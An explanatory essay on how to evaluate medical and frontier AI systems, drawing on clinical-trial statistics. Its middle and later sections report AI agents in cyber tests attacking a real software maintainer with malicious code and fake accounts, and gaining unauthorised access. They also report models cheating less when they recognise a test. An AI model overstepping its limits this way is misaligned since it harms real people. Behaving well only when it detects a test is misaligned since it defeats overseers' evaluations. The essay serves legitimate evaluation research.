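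All-cause mortality is an appealing reward for a medical AI system because patients care about it and nobody disputes who has died. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used it to train a system for treating sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about the doses.

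The AI Clinician learned from past records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and never treated anybody. The researchers split as much as 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and sorted patients into 750 typical states using 48 variables, such as vital signs. At each step, the system could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. At the end of each record, it gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died.

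The final test used 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome. These were also old records, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the system. The system's estimated score was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time.

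That score is too good to be true. Points lost 1% of their value for each step of delay, so a patient who survived a full 72-hour record earned 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, so the doctors should have averaged about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6 points, close to the reported figure. If most records ran the full 72 hours, as this conversion assumes, a score of 84.5 means that almost nobody would have died. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this, but wrote that even a small fall in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and called for tests on new patients.

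The estimation method helps explain the figure because it gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose the doses the system would have chosen. If doctors agreed with the system half the time, independently at each step, the chance of agreement at all 18 steps would be 1 in 262,144, so we would expect to find no such patient among 79,073. Real doses often stay the same for hours, which makes long agreement more common. But a small minority of records can still dominate the estimate, and if those few patients mostly survived, the system will look nearly perfect.

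More records would reduce that problem but would not remove confounding, because doctors adjust doses in response to things that the 48 variables miss. Patients whose doses matched the recommendations had the lowest mortality, while those who got more or less died more often. The advice may have been good, but the system could recommend only doses that doctors commonly gave to patients in the same state, so a large departure may just mean that the case was unusually difficult. The Coronary Drug Project showed how misleading such comparisons can be, because patients who took their placebo faithfully outlived those who didn't.

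The reward was also sparse, since the system got feedback only once per patient, after as many as 18 decisions. It had to compare 18,750 combinations of state and dose using training records that contained about 2,600 deaths. All-cause mortality is often too noisy for judging one drug, and it is much noisier for judging thousands of choices.

The researchers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. They identified these patients partly by whether they had died within a day of the end of the record. The reason for the exclusion is sensible, but removing patients partly because they died can bias a result, as it did in the Anturane trial.

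Survival was the right goal for the AI Clinician, but the algorithm could only maximise an estimate of survival. Training on such a proxy favours actions that score well because of errors in the proxy. In a randomised trial, by contrast, investigators count the deaths that actually happen.

Jeter (2019) soon criticized the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complaining that enthusiasm for medical AI had let researchers work "with relatively little oversight". The system's developers replied to reviewers in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still saw a "severe evaluation challenge" in the field, both in judging treatments during learning and in judging the finished policy.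 They proposed adding major causes of death and indicators from treatment guidelines to the reward, which gives the system more feedback but also brings back surrogate endpoints.

Another follow-up, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe. Prescribing is an intermediate outcome, so the experiment can't show whether patients would live longer.

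*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did count deaths. The model it tested reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts the patient's risk of dying. The trial randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 doctors. In the intervention group, doctors received the model's report and a warning if the patient's risk was high. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes that the trial was single-blind and took place at two hospitals in Taiwan.

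| | AI Clinician | Electrocardiogram alert |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Recommended doses every four hours | Warned doctors about patients at high risk |
| Role of death in training | Reward for choosing treatments | Outcome to predict |
| How researchers tested it | Estimate from 79,073 old records | Randomised trial with 15,965 patients |
| Main result | Score of 84.5, against 56.9 for doctors | 3.6% died within 90 days, against 4.3% of controls |

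The hazard ratio for death was 0.83 (95% CI 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, it was 0.69 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.90), and the high-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care. Death was also part of this model's training, but the model only predicted death and did not choose treatments, so it could not learn to exploit errors in estimated treatment effects.

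The result needs confirmation, because the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is roughly 19 deaths against 2 if about a tenth of patients were high-risk. Lin and colleagues say it is still unclear exactly how the alert saved lives. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that a trial of a different alert, which flagged weak pumping of the heart, found no difference in deaths, a secondary endpoint (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% CI 0.84 to 1.17). Randomised evidence on mortality is still scarce. Topol found no trial with mortality as its primary endpoint among 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI. In a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the trial of the first alert was the only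 randomised one whose primary outcome was a mortality benefit.

Developers can train on outcomes if they then judge the finished system by deaths among new, randomised patients, not by the estimate they trained it on. The position paper *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* argues that current systems learn about treatment mainly from human opinions and published texts, and that data from randomised experiments and patient databases should be a substantial part of both training and evaluation. The argument is strong because opinions can be wrong too. A model trained on medical opinion in the mid-1980s would probably have recommended the drugs that CAST found to be deadly.

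### Models that recognise a test

Patients in a blinded trial don't know which treatment they are getting, but they know they are in a trial and may look after themselves better because of it. This does little harm to the comparison because it affects both groups alike. In an AI evaluation, the model takes the place of the treatment, and it may detect that it is being tested. Two models may differ in how often they detect this, so the effect may not be equal for both.

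The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise, it had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and had given the model access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) by submitting malicious code to a public project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

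During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer in its reasoning as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They recreated the situation with simulated internet responses and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. About four edits were enough for the model to usually answer, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

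A questionnaire would have been a poor surrogate for behaviour, because six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning included a statement that the results from its software tools were fabricated.

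| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Below 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Below 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Below 10% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Below 10% |

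Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are simulated, which could apply to GPT-6 Astra, or hold back if it realises that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing came from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

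Some low scores were also less reassuring because, when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, whereas that of Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly referred to the rules or the harm.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of tests and misbehaves at its true rate p in the rest, the measured rate will be (1 − a) × p. A measured rate of 1% could then mean a true rate of 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, or 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero whatever the true rate is.

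Models are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal workings. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within months. As cheema points out, Anthropic's figures don't show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

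In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested for that effect by giving Anthropic's Fable models a task with an obvious way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

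Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so the evaluations understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. A model's behavior in a test may therefore depend more on whether it guesses the test's purpose than on whether it suspects it is being tested.

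Developers can't blind a model completely, but these experiments suggest that the best alternative is to randomise whether it gets a cue that it is being tested and measure how much its behaviour changes. A model that acts the same way with and without the cue is easier to trust, even if it recognises every test. But if a model already suspects a test, adding the cue measures only the effect of making it more certain.

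More realistic tests can help too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment, though newer models may be better at it. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5's reasoning described its situation as simulated when its target was a real person.

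### Failures that are rare and linked

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

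The rule assumes that the runs are independent. Medical researchers have to correct for dependence when they randomise whole hospitals, because patients in one hospital tend to resemble each other. With n patients in clusters of m, and a correlation r between patients in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

In a trial with 2,000 patients, 50 per hospital, and a within-hospital correlation of 0.02, clustering reduces the effective sample size to about 1,010. If we treat 10,000 runs of one AI model as a single cluster and assume a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.5), or about 2.

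The rule of three applies to how often one particular model fails on tasks like those in the test, so it doesn't matter that every run used the same model. The effective sample size of 2 applies to questions about models in general, such as whether the next model trained in the same way will be safe. For that question, 10,000 runs of one model give about as much information as one run each of two unrelated models.

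Clustering can matter for a single model too if testers keep repeating the same tasks. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs consisted of 25 scenarios, each repeated 120 times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. The effective sample size would be about 50, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of roughly 6% on the failure rate. This is a rough guide, because nobody can estimate the correlation between failures from a test with no failures.

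Failures are also linked once a model is deployed, because every customer runs the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies use it, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day, and a month of monitoring will reveal the problem. If they all have the same trigger, all 1,000 companies have a failure on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average rate is the same, but a month of monitoring would have a 97% chance of finding nothing.

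The 2026 security incidents were clustered in this way. CTech reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the institute's 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's agent, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. It went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other agents did so in 1 of their 79, so the overall rate of 8% understates the rate for Mythos 5 and overstates it for the others.

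Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, which suggests a rate of 1 in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation and then mistakenly connected them to the internet. An earlier search, limited to about 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet during a cyber test, had found three of the four, or 1 in 47,000. The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger when the same mistake happens again.

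However, developers can often fix linked failures everywhere at once. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 because of a rare gene, its maker can't correct the molecule in people who have already swallowed it. An AI company that finds a trigger can block it for every customer the same day. Testers can also look for triggers by varying the situations they test instead of repeating them.

AI companies can also examine far more cases than drug companies can, and more closely. In Anthropic's search, a simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed them. Such searches still miss some cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January 2026, and the company found that incident only in August while gathering material for METR.

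### Changing models, worn-out tests and missing control groups

A drug company that alters a molecule has a new drug and must test it again. AI developers alter their models every few weeks or months, so evidence about them soon goes out of date. The electrocardiogram trial followed patients for 90 days, and many AI products change within that time. When the report on Mythos 5's July attack came out in October, it already included results for newer Anthropic models. peralice had argued that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested, but the release of Fable 5.2 made that finding out of date within four days.

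Some evidence remains useful after the model it came from is replaced. How patients phrase their questions, and what they do with the answers, may change slowly even if the model changes every month. Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a card stating their assumptions, such as who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the relevant information, and whether the model or a person makes the final decision. A hospital considering a new model could then check which assumptions hold for its own patients, though it would still have to test the model.

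Test scores also become less reliable when developers repeatedly use them to choose changes. Suppose a model passes half of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks, and its developers try 100 changes that don't improve it. Each change randomly resets the results on a different set of ten tasks, with an even chance of passing each one, and the developers keep it only if the score rises. Luck then adds an average of 0.88 passes per change tried. After 100 changes, the score has risen from 50% to about 59%, but the model would still pass 50% of new tasks.

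Clinical investigators avoid this by recruiting new patients for each trial, and AI developers can write new tasks. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so developers should run both the old and new versions of the model on them, using the old version as a control group.

Once a model is in use, there may be no control group. If a company gives all its customers a new version of its support system on the same day and the share of resolved problems rises, the company can't tell whether the update helped or customers had easier questions that month.

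The usual remedy is a random hold-out, a small group kept on the old version, which Schultzberg's audits also use. With 5% of users held out, a company needs about five times as many users in total to detect a given effect as it would with an even split. A service with millions of users can manage this, though the company has to keep running two models. It would also be hard to justify leaving people on an old version known to be dangerous, much as it would be to keep giving patients a placebo after a drug has proved to save lives.

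Hold-outs don't work well when the harm spreads beyond the users. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked was in neither a treatment group nor a control group. If an agent damages software that both groups rely on, both will suffer and the comparison will show no difference. Vaccine researchers have a related problem, because vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours, but they can randomise whole communities instead of individuals. An AI company could randomise whole organisations or regions, but it would have fewer independent units to compare, and some harms would still cross the boundaries.

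For harms like these, a staged release can at least limit the damage. The company gives the model to a few users, watches for problems, and then expands. It can use the rule of three to estimate how fast it can safely expand. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many tasks should produce at most about 30 failures. If 30 would be too many, given how bad each failure would be, the next stage should be smaller.

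The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this approach from the case of an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but wants staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation to become the main means of control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

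A staged release works best against failures that are frequent and independent. If a failure depends on a trigger that the first users never encounter, such as a new type of attack or a task that only large companies have, a first stage without failures is weak evidence about the next. The company then has to notice the first failures quickly and be able to withdraw the model.
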